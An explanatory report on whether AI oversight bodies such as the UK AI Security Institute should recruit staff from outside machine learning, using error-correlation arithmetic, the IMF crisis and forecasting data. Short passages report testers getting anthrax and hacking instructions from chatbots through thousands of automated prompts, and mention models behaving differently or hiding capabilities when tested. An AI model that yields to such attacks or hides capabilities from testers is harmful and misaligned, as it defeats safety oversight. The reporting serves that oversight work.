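# Recruiting AI Overseers from Outside Machine Learning

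## Who oversees advanced AI, and what fields do they come from?

AI oversight bodies are public or private organisations that test, audit or judge the safety of advanced AI systems. Almost all are new. The British government founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Non-profit testers, private auditors and boards attached to AI companies do related work. Most of them concentrate on frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best in existence.

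Advanced AI systems come out of machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Oversight bodies hire many of their technical staff from this field, often from the companies whose products they test, because few other people know the systems as well. But people who learned the same methods in the same places may share blind spots, and a panel whose members all make the same mistake does no better than any one of them. How much this matters depends on the error correlation, which runs from 0, when two judges' mistakes are unrelated, to 1, when they are identical.

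One possible remedy is to recruit overseers from aviation, nuclear power, biosecurity, cybersecurity, economics, and social science. Here, a machine-learning insider is an overseer who trained in machine learning, or who built a career in AI laboratories or the AI safety research community. An outside recruit is an overseer who trained and worked in another field before joining AI oversight. Some people partly fit both definitions, such as a virologist who has spent five years adapting protein-design models, and oversight bodies are keen to hire them.

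### What the overseers have to judge

Most of the daily work is testing, which informs three judgements. One is whether something a model can do is dangerous. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), first published in the New York Times, reports that in spring 2026 the AI Security Institute found models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker. The hacker would usually need 20 hours. A machine-learning researcher can measure how often a model finishes the attack and at what cost. How much harm would follow depends on how well real companies defend their networks and on how many would-be attackers are held back only by a lack of skill. Someone who has defended networks for a living can probably judge both better than the researcher can.

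The institute also tests safeguards, the refusals and filters that developers add to prevent misuse. A reporter for the same article watched four of its staff try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. Direct requests failed, so they used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts and eventually got a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. On another occasion, the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Whether a safeguard that holds for six hours against experts is poor or fairly good depends on who the attackers are and what else they could try, which testers cannot determine from the model alone.

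Finally, overseers judge whether the evidence is good enough to rely on. A biological design model may do well in computer tests but produce designs that fail in the laboratory. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 job advert, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, lists checking for this among the duties. A chatbot may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that grade how much an auditor takes on trust. At the lowest level, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so for now every verdict depends partly on someone's judgement of how much trust is reasonable.

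The AI Security Institute assigns most of this work to a single job, head of cyber and autonomous systems, and only part of that job is machine learning. The head defines which capabilities matter, how to measure them, how the results map onto risk models, and how to combine the evidence for decision-makers across government.

The institute's findings are not binding. Beaumont (2025), its director at the time, reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, but it has no legal power to make a company provide one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe how fragile this arrangement is. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days.

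### The staff of the AI Security Institute

Until August 2026 the institute's interim director was Adam Beaumont, a national security official and former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency (*Adam Beaumont*, his government biography). He then returned to GCHQ. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that Henry de Zoete became director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer. By 30 November the two were writing to the prime minister as the institute's "Directors" (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

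Neither De Zoete nor Burnikell has a background in machine-learning research. De Zoete advised the government on AI, technology and investment for years, helped to set up the institute, and founded the start-up Look After My Bills. Burnikell is a career civil servant who worked on the Covid-19 taskforce and the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees, then moved into AI safety with the taskforce that became the institute. According to the official biography *Nate Burnikell*, he later led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams. So an outside recruit has already run the testing at the largest body of this kind, though after three years there he may no longer think like an outsider.

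The scientific posts went to people with careers in AI laboratories. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute's *Equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks* named Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, as chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist and Chris Summerfield was research director; between them they had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Leung left the technology post at the end of September to become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October the institute invited expressions of interest from candidates for research director, and by November it listed Irving as its former chief scientist. At the end of 2026 there was therefore turnover in the posts with the most influence over how testing is done.

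Staff figures below the leadership level are imprecise. The AI Security Institute reports "100+ technical staff" from industry, academic and non-profit laboratories. The Star gives a total of roughly 100 employees, from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announced the hiring of one of the institute's strategists, describes the institute's growth from dozens to hundreds of staff in two years. A workforce in the low hundreds, a large share of it technical, would fit all of these except The Star's figure. The institute does not seem to publish a breakdown by profession, and there is no public count of its national security staff. It says only that its policy, operations and strategy teams include people from the prime minister's office and the national security community, and that its advisory board combines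 national security and machine-learning leaders.

The closest thing to hard data comes from the Civil Service Commission, which regulates fair hiring in the British civil service. *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 senior appointments to the institute between April and October 2025, all on temporary 24-month terms. Seven have "software engineer", "research engineer" or a close variant in the job title. The others include a head of alignment (the study of whether AI systems behave as their makers intend), a head of testing, a data scientist working on societal resilience and a chief information security officer. None of the 15 titles suggests work in aviation, nuclear safety, biology or economics, though titles are weak evidence of background, since a "research engineer" may have begun as a physicist or a neuroscientist.

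The institute hired these people without the usual open competition. Its parent department argued that it had to move fast and needed highly specialised AI and technical skills "that could not be found across government", according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Pay is also set to attract AI specialists. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, which would be a high salary for a bacteriologist, but many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to come.

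Outside recruits are easiest to find in the teams that each deal with a particular kind of harm. The AI Security Institute's chemical-biological team has around 20 people, according to an undated advert from the institute. The August 2026 advert lists virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts and long-standing policy specialists alongside machine-learning researchers and software engineers. The cyber team mixes cybersecurity researchers with machine-learning researchers and two kinds of engineer (Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, another undated advert). The human influence team, which studies how AI systems change people's attitudes and behaviour, uses methods from computational social science, cognitive science and behavioural science, and runs large randomised trials. Neither the cyber team nor the human influence team has a published headcount.

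Some posts that draw on other fields still require knowledge of machine learning. The biological models post calls for a "strong machine-learning background" and practical experience of training or evaluating models, while deep expertise in a life science is only desirable. Applicants for the AI Security Institute's *Research Assistant* post in human influence must know how developers train and evaluate frontier models. The institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* advert does not require a machine-learning researcher, but the successful candidate must be fluent enough to talk with researchers constantly, offer "critical challenge", and "respect their expertise". Some posts also require security vetting, which normally takes about ten years of residence in Britain and further reduces the number of eligible applicants.

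There are good reasons for this filter, since a biologist who cannot read evaluations is of limited use to the people who write them. But it favours specialists who already know how machine-learning researchers work, and their mistakes may be the most similar to those of insiders. A handful of adverts is too few to tell how strong that effect is.

### Other oversight bodies

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the national standards agency NIST. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Like the British institute, it tests models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit the two with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. It is much smaller, with a 2026 budget of about $10 million according to The Star, compared with the £66 million a year that the British institute reports. No official breakdown of its staff by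 field of training seems to exist.

The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which under the EU's AI Act can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine the companies. When the Commission launched the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists, economists and administrative assistants, but did not say how many of each. A regulator that may have to defend a fine in court needs lawyers, and they may never have a say in whether a capability is dangerous. The mix of professions therefore does not show that the Commission wanted people from more fields to make technical judgements.

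METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Its founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI. METR also seems to publish no count of its staff by profession.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no financial stake in the company and choose part of its board, so they judge the company's leaders and leave model testing to others. Anthropic announced five founding trustees in 2023. One, Paul Christiano, was an AI researcher, and the others ran a policy research institute, a global health organisation, a development charity and a philanthropic group. By background, this founding group was the most varied of all the panels, but it was also the furthest from the technical evidence. The membership has since changed.

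Christiano's career illustrates how small this field has been. He led alignment research at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR. He advised the British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, helped to launch the Trust, and left it in 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US institute. Because one person can have a role in five institutions, the number of institutions is a poor measure of the number of independent opinions, though the overlap doesn't prove that all five make the same mistakes.

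### The supply of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do far more of this work, with secure access to confidential company information. They list increasing the number of audit providers quickly "without compromising quality" among the four most urgent challenges. They say an audit team needs deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggest subcontracting or consortia where no single organisation has all of it. They also propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, and an accreditation programme with graded certificates and endorsements for specialities.

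Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite 12,500 jobs in Britain's AI assurance sector. That figure includes think tanks and consultancies, however, and probably only a small share of these workers could audit a frontier developer.

The independence that Brundage and colleagues want to protect is chiefly commercial and political. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies could not pick a lenient one. They would also observe a cooling-off period when moving between industry and auditing, in either direction. The cooling-off rule is only worth having if people make such moves often. An auditor could follow all these rules and still have learned everything they know about AI safety at a rival laboratory.

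The paper argues that external auditors widen the range of expertise and guard against groupthink, the habit in close-knit teams of suppressing doubts and explaining away warnings. The groupthink argument is persuasive about loyalty and office pressure, because auditors don't work alongside the people whose launch they are delaying. It is less persuasive about assumptions that auditors and developers both picked up in graduate school. The paper also calls for the field to import best practices quickly from more mature industries, but it leaves open whether those practices can be adopted without the people who have long worked with them. Only one of its 48 authors, from the product-testing company UL Solutions, lists an affiliation in traditional safety testing.

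### What happened at the IMF

Economics has a well-documented case of a watchdog whose staff made the same mistake together. The International Monetary Fund, whose jobs include monitoring the world economy and warning governments of trouble, gave very little warning of the financial crisis that began in 2007. In April of that year, its main forecast described the risks to the world economy as lower than they had been six months earlier.

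The Fund's Independent Evaluation Office, which answers to the Fund's board rather than its management, investigated the failure and published *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* in 2011. The evaluators reviewed the Fund's work from 2004 to 2007 and found a cohesive staff of macroeconomists, most of whom believed that market discipline and self-regulation would keep large financial institutions out of serious difficulty. Their preferred models largely left out banks and asset markets, and few of them examined balance sheets closely. The evaluators called this groupthink and recommended, among other remedies, a broader mix of professions, with more financial-sector experts and more people who had worked in markets.

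That is the argument for recruiting outsiders, but the evaluators found other causes too. Departments did not share what they knew. Staff saw little reward for contrarian views and felt limits on how far they could criticise the Fund's largest member countries. They also hesitated to challenge the central banks and regulators of rich countries, which had better data and many highly qualified economists. The evaluators called this intellectual capture. There was some dissent. Raghuram Rajan, then the Fund's chief economist, warned in 2005 that financial innovation might have made the financial system more fragile, but his warning had little effect on the Fund's work.

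The evaluators wrote with hindsight, and the failure had so many causes that nobody can say how much of it came from shared training. Plenty of banks and rating agencies also missed the crisis, though they were full of the market professionals the Fund lacked. The evaluators' point about capture may be more worrying for AI. The British institute's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained, and the companies they assess can outbid the institute for staff. If trained economists at the Fund felt unable to contradict better-informed economists elsewhere, a nuclear engineer among machine-learning researchers could easily feel the same.

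### Two predictions

People who expect outside recruits to help think they will judge models independently of the insiders. On this view, a safety engineer or an epidemiologist brings habits from the old job about what counts as proof, which failures to look for first, and when to refuse to sign off. Their first opinions on a model should therefore differ consistently from the insiders', and some of the difference should remain after discussion. They should also make different mistakes, so that the panel as a whole makes fewer. Disagreement alone would not be enough, because a recruit who is independent but usually wrong makes the panel worse.

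The rival prediction is that recruits will defer, replacing some or all of their own judgement with that of people they think know more. A recruit arrives with a different view, finds that every argument depends on details of training runs and test design, and moves towards the specialists' position. Someone who knows less about a question is often right to give way. But the new member then adds hardly any information to the panel, and an observer who counts the professions represented on it will think it more independent than it is.

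The two predictions differ most clearly on how far what recruits sign will depart from what they thought before hearing from the insiders. Both predictions could also hold for the same person. A virologist might overrule the machine-learning team on whether a protocol would work in the lab, but take its word on whether the model had been hiding its capabilities.

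## How much can one differently trained member reduce a panel's error?

Simple arithmetic gives rough numbers for both predictions. Suppose a panel estimates the chance that a skilled attacker will get past a chatbot's safeguards within a month by taking the unweighted average of its members' answers. Each member's error is the difference between their answer and the truth. Assume for now that all members are equally accurate and that nobody leans consistently high or low. A member's typical error is then the standard deviation of their errors, σ, and the variance is σ².

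### Why more of the same judges add little

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus one covariance for every ordered pair of members. If the errors of n members correlate at r, there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing the total by n² gives

variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

When r is 0 this is σ²/n, and the error keeps shrinking as the panel grows. When r is above 0 the variance can't fall below rσ², however many people join. A panel of m fully independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m, so setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

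m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

A panel's effective number of independent members can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between members' errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. Pollsters need it because neighbours tend to answer alike, so ten interviews on one street provide less information than ten spread across a city.

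If the errors of nine machine-learning insiders correlate at 0.6, the panel is equivalent to 9/5.8, or 1.55, independent judges. If each insider is typically off by 10 percentage points, their average is typically off by 8.0, compared with 3.3 for nine independent judges. Hiring more insiders hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.6, or 1.67, independent judges.

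Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied a more general form of this problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, where the sources could be experts, forecasts or instruments. They focused especially on errors that follow a joint normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

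The assumed 0.6 may be too high. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice sent the same papers to two separately staffed committees. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, reports that the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.59, and that one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Some of the agreement came from real differences in paper quality, so the committees' errors must have been less correlated than their scores, and individual reviewers' errors less correlated still. But conference reviewers do much of their work alone, and staff who discuss the same test results every day probably make more similar errors.

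### Replacing insiders with outsiders

Now replace three of the nine insiders with outside recruits who are just as accurate. Suppose the outsiders' errors correlate at 0.6 with each other, because they all come from the same field and have its blind spots, but at only 0.2 with the insiders' errors. In units of σ², the panel has:

- nine variances, which add 9
- 30 ordered pairs of insiders at 0.6, which add 18
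- six ordered pairs of outsiders at 0.6, which add 3.6
- 36 ordered mixed pairs at 0.2, which add 7.2

The mixed panel's total is 37.8, compared with 52.2 for nine insiders. Dividing 81 by each total gives the equivalent of 2.14 independent judges for the mixed panel and, as before, 1.55 for the insiders.

One outsider makes the panel worth 1.77 independent members, more than any number of extra insiders could, and cuts its typical error by about 6%. A second outsider raises the figure to 1.98 and a third to 2.14, but a fourth raises it only to 2.24 and a fifth adds nothing, because the outsiders are by then becoming the larger group. Recruiting outsiders from several fields would do better. If three outsiders' errors correlated at 0.2 with each other, as they do with the insiders' errors, the panel would be worth 2.29 instead of 2.14.

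These gains depend on the outsiders making different mistakes from the insiders. If their errors correlate with the insiders' at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the panel is worth only 1.80 independent members. That could easily happen where an employer seeks biologists who already know machine learning, as the British institute does in some of its adverts. The general level of correlation matters less. If every correlation in the example is halved, the swap takes the panel from 2.65 to 3.46 and cuts its typical error by 13% instead of 15%.

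The figures so far assume that the outsiders keep to their own opinions. Suppose instead that each hears the six insiders first and then reports a figure halfway between their own estimate and the insiders' average. The outsiders' own views then carry one sixth of the weight in the final average instead of one third, and the panel is worth 1.86. If they defer completely, the final figure is the average of the six insiders, and the panel is worth 1.50. That is slightly worse than the original panel, even though this one has nine members from two professions.

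| Panel | Effective number of judges | Typical error of the average, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nine insiders | 1.55 | 8.0 |
| Eight insiders, one outsider | 1.77 | 7.5 |
| Six insiders, three outsiders who keep their own views | 2.14 | 6.8 |
| Six insiders, three outsiders who defer by half | 1.86 | 7.3 |
| Six insiders, three outsiders who defer wholly | 1.50 | 8.2 |

### Less accurate outsiders

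On many questions about AI models, the outsiders will know less than the insiders. If their typical error is s times an insider's, the three outsiders' own terms in the sum grow with s² and the mixed terms with s, so the total becomes 24 + 6.6s² + 7.2s. This reaches 52.2, the total for nine insiders, when s is about 1.6. So if an insider's typical error is 10 points, the swap reduces the panel's error as long as an outsider's is less than 16. A lone outsider has only a ninth of the weight, so their typical error can be as much as 20 points before the panel's error rises. Economists have tried to measure this accuracy gap for the external members of central bank committees.

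Some deference improves the panel's accuracy when the outsiders are less accurate than the insiders. At the break-even point of 16 points, a plain average gives the outsiders a third of the weight, while the weight that minimises the panel's variance is about 18%. Outsiders who defer by half end up with 17%, which is almost ideal, and the panel is worth 1.66 instead of 1.55. Deference does damage when recruits give way on questions they understand as well as the insiders do, such as whether a protocol would work in a laboratory. A chair could also leave everyone's estimates unchanged and apply the 18% weight afterwards, and would then know what the recruits had thought.

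With the best possible weights, the swap would reduce the panel's error until the outsiders' typical error was about twice the insiders'. But the chair would need to know how accurate each member is and how correlated their errors are. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), a follow-up to Clemen and Winkler, examines how much information each additional expert adds when correlated with those already there. Few oversight bodies are likely to have enough scored judgements to work this out for their own staff, and a plain average needs none.

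### Shared bias and majority votes

The assumption that no member leans consistently in one direction understates a panel's error. If all nine members overrate a safeguard by 10 points, so does their average. Arbuzov gives the example of twelve evaluators whose similar training makes their biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their ratings reduces those biases only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, but it cuts random noise to 0.29 of one member's. The panel would look steady and confident but be nearly as biased as a single member.

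Outsiders can reduce a panel's error more here than the formula suggests. If six insiders each lean 10 points towards trusting the safeguard, adding three unbiased outsiders reduces the panel's average lean to 6.7 points. Adding three outsiders who each lean 10 points the other way reduces it to 3.3, even though each is as biased as the insiders.

Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, compared real forecasting crowds with artificial ones made up of unbiased forecasters. The artificial crowds beat most of their members in practically every forecast, while the real ones did so in fewer than 70% of forecasts and beat every member in fewer than 2%. Crowds with more spread-out estimates also tended to make larger errors, so disagreement alone is a poor sign that a panel has useful variety.

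Many safety verdicts are a yes or a no, so a panel may decide by vote. The classic argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, which shows that if each voter is right more often than wrong and votes independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows, approaching certainty. Correlated errors weaken this result too, but the effective number is only a guide here, because correlations between pairs don't determine how often five or more members fail together.

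Voting also limits a minority's influence. On a panel of six insiders and three outsiders, where five votes win, the outsiders can change the verdict only if at least two insiders side with them. If the panel averages its members' estimates instead, the outsiders' estimates always count.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on nine AI models from seven developers. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli marked them against the majority view of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. On the 319 items where all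 nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Six of the models each lowered the panel's accuracy, so removing any one of them improved it.

These were AI judges on a language task, and the people who labelled the same items seem to have been less alike. Ten human labels were worth roughly four to six independent ones, if one treats the labellers as interchangeable. Kohli also found that models from the same developer had only slightly more similar errors than models from different developers, and the three most similar pairs each came from different developers. A different employer, or even a different degree, may likewise be weak evidence that a candidate makes different mistakes.

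Kohli also tried weighting the votes to account for the correlations. This closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on one set of questions but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

### Can diversity beat ability?

People who favour mixed teams often cite a paper that Hong and Page (2004) published as *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The paper's problem solvers are simple search rules that look for the highest of 2,000 random values, each between 0 and 100, arranged in a circle. Each rule has three step lengths, which set how many places ahead it checks. It moves when it finds a higher value and stops when none of its three steps leads to one. In a group, each rule starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no rule can find a higher value.

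In one typical run, the ten best rules averaged 87.1 on their own and reached 93.2 together. Ten rules picked at random averaged 85.6 but reached 94.7 together. The best rules resembled each other and so got stuck in the same places, which is a form of correlated error. The random group's lead held up over 50 trials, though it shrank to about one point when the groups had 20 members. Picking at random sacrificed very little ability in this experiment, because the best rule scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3.

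Hong and Page also proved that, under four assumptions and for suitable group sizes, a randomly drawn group will do better than an equally large group of the best individuals from a bigger draw. The assumptions are that no problem solver ever makes a starting point worse, that none always finds the best solution, that any other solution can be improved by at least one of them, and that there is a single best performer.

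In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both the theorem and the experiment. The theorem is false as stated, because it needs the extra condition that no two solutions have the same value. Once corrected, it is close to trivial. Thompson explains why using a die whose six faces stand for six problem solvers. If you roll it 50 times, the resulting group will almost certainly contain all six, who together always succeed. If you roll it 10,000 times and keep the best 50, you will almost certainly have 50 copies of the best solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The proof depends on these identical copies, which no employer could hire. Hong and Page had acknowledged that the identical copies were a feature of their simplified version, and said that in a more general version the best performers would be similar but not necessarily identical.

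Thompson also reran the experiment and got the same result. But groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median random group. An oversight body that recruits from as many professions as possible could make the same mistake, since counting job titles is an even cruder measure of how differently people think.

Later work has mostly supported the critics. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models can't reliably show when. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the assumptions and derives the opposite result, that ability beats diversity. Because modest changes in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion, the Hong-Page theorem is weak support for any hiring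 policy.

The search model fits one part of AI oversight quite well. People trying to break a safeguard can see at once whether an attack has worked, and a team with varied tricks is less likely to run out of ideas at the same point. The model fits less well when the panel judges how much harm would follow, because nobody on it can check who is right. Oversight involves both estimating quantities and solving hard technical problems. According to the research reviewed in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity matters more than individual ability when a group is estimating a quantity, and ability matters more when the problem is technical and hard to solve.

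### Grant reviewers who know the field

Real panels rarely produce the data needed to compare expertise with bias. An exception is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of working scientists score grant applications. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that these reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The figures below come from the paper's 2013 draft, which covers 93,558 applications.

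Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists attract more citations, so a simple comparison would have confused closeness with quality. Li therefore compared applicants who were reviewed in the same meeting and cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have similar scientific records to temporary ones but more influence. To measure quality, Li counted later citations to the research each applicant had proposed. Li could do this even for rejected applications, because applicants often propose work that is nearly finished.

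Each extra permanent member who was close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. About 0.5 points of this was bias, which helped weak applications as much as strong ones. But committees with a close permanent member also responded over 50% more strongly to differences in quality. Li estimated that if committees had treated these applicants like any others, the funded research would have produced 2 to 3% fewer publications and citations. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives the loss as around 3%. In the published abstract, Li says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

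So the best-informed reviewers were worth having despite their bias, but not by much. Differences between committees were larger. A one-standard-deviation rise in an application's quality increased its chance of funding by 6.3 percentage points in the median committee and by 13.3 points in one at the 75th percentile. In roughly the bottom quarter of committees, better applications were less likely to be funded.

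Li's result is a reason not to remove insiders from AI oversight panels just because they are close to the work, but it is weaker evidence about outside recruits. Li's less informed reviewers were still biomedical scientists, who knew far more about the applications than an aviation engineer knows about language models, so the loss of expertise could be greater in AI. On the other hand, Li measured the quality of applications by citations, which come largely from the reviewers' own research communities. If a whole field overrated a line of work, the citations would make its members look like good judges of that work.

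NIH committees' procedures also encourage some deference. Up to three reviewers score an application before the meeting and open the discussion. In many committees, members who vote outside the range of those scores must give a reason. The final score is the average of all the members' anonymous votes, so some votes may partly copy the initial reviewers' opinions.

Reviewers who know a field well aren't always kinder to work in it, either. Krisch's *Tough Crowd* reports a study by Stephen Gallo and colleagues in which the harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew the field best. Boudreau's January 2026 review of randomised experiments on peer review found that there were still few studies of cause and effect. An oversight body therefore has to check whether its insiders are too lenient or too harsh towards AI models before it corrects for leniency.

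## Do economists, policy analysts and forecasters judge AI differently from computer scientists?

The largest body of evidence on whether outside recruits make different mistakes from insiders comes from forecasting. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company staff the same questions about AI. The four groups gave much the same answers. In an earlier tournament, in 2022, AI specialists and generalist forecasters disagreed sharply about the dangers of AI, and months of discussion did not bring them to agreement.

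### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute plans to run its monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, in which 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 AI company employees and 68 economists. Participants also included 60 superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the American public.

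The institute wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. It invited heavily cited AI researchers, people who wrote top-rated conference papers, economists who write about AI or sit on a panel of prominent US economists, staff at companies that build leading models, and researchers at AI policy institutions. More than half of the computer scientists and 79% of the economists are professors. About a quarter of the industry group work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

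Murphy and colleagues sorted these people by current employer, not by training, so an economist at an AI company counts as industry and a computer scientist at a think tank counts as policy. The policy group also includes staff of GovAI, Epoch AI and the Future of Life Institute, which are close to the AI safety research community, so some of its members would not count as outside recruits. The economists provide the clearest test of whether people in a different profession judge AI differently.

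Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it. Some questions ask for the probability of an event. Others ask for a quantity, such as the percentage of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide in 2030. For most quantity questions, respondents give a central estimate, a low figure and a high figure. They choose the low and high figures so that they see a 25% chance of the true value being below the low one and a 25% chance of it being above the high one. The topics include investment, electricity use, test scores, adoption and effects on society. Every question comes with background data and rules for deciding the outcome, and the institute pays prizes for accuracy. Respondents also explain their answers in writing.

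Murphy and colleagues compared four professions' forecasts of AI progress and concluded that there are no systematic differences. They used 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress. These came from only 14 questions, because many questions covered several years and several percentiles. Comparing every pair of professions on each forecast gave 408 comparisons, of which 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level. Murphy and colleagues considered this close enough to the 20 or so that chance alone would produce. They found no support for the popular belief that economists are sceptics and AI company staff are optimists.

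They also warn that comparisons between such small groups can miss real differences. Murphy and colleagues measure a gap by the chance that a random member of one group predicts faster progress than a random member of the other, minus the chance of the reverse. The gap between experts and the public averaged 16 points, so a random expert predicted faster progress than a random member of the public about 58 times in 100. The second survey had 63 computer scientists, 60 economists, 57 industry staff and 97 policy researchers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). As a rough estimate, a test with 60 people on each side would detect a 16-point gap only about a third of the time. Even so, if every pair of professions were that far apart, about 130 of the 408 comparisons should have been significant. Murphy and colleagues found 32, which is roughly what gaps of about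 five points would produce. The professions may well differ a little, and they could differ a lot on one or two questions, but widespread large differences are unlikely.

Individual experts differ much more than professions do. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, but a quarter of experts said 9% or less and a quarter said 30% or more. Asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from AI-discovered drugs, a quarter said 10% or less and a quarter said 50% or more. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, disagreement between experts made up 51% of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. Murphy and colleagues do not split the 51% by profession, but the 408 comparisons suggest that profession explains little of it.

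### What similar averages mean for a panel

Similar averages don't show how correlated the experts' errors are, so they aren't enough to calculate the panel's effective number of judges. If AI assists with 18% of work hours in 2030, the experts' errors will fall on both sides of the truth and largely cancel out. If it assists with 40%, more than three-quarters of the experts will have forecast too low. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so only the outcome can show whether the experts shared a mistake.

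On questions about how fast AI will advance and spread, economists and computer scientists in LEAP gave similar forecasts on average. An economist's errors are therefore probably about as correlated with a computer scientist's as another computer scientist's would be. LEAP's results don't show the large difference in correlation that made the outsiders useful in the nine-member panel. For these questions, a chair who wants varied opinions may do better with two computer scientists who disagree than with a computer scientist and an economist who agree.

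At least one forecast by the full panel, which included all four professions, has already proved wrong. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median forecast for reaching 33% was therefore about five years too late. The institute gives no breakdown by profession, so one group may have done better than the rest.

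Another LEAP result needed a correction. Experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would later choose each as the best match. On average, they expected 23% to choose rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but someone could be nearly certain that about a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" and still think rapid progress very unlikely. After readers objected, the institute corrected both the paper and its announcement of the panel, *Introducing LEAP*. The comparison between professions is largely unaffected, because every group answered the same question, which was only one of 14.

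### The 2026 surveys

The institute's summaries of its 2026 surveys treat the experts as one group, so the finding about professions is still based on the 2025 data. The superforecasters' predictions, however, have changed since 2025. That year, they predicted less progress than the experts in 26% of the 68 forecasts and more in 4%, with no significant difference in the rest. Some gaps were large. For example, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%.

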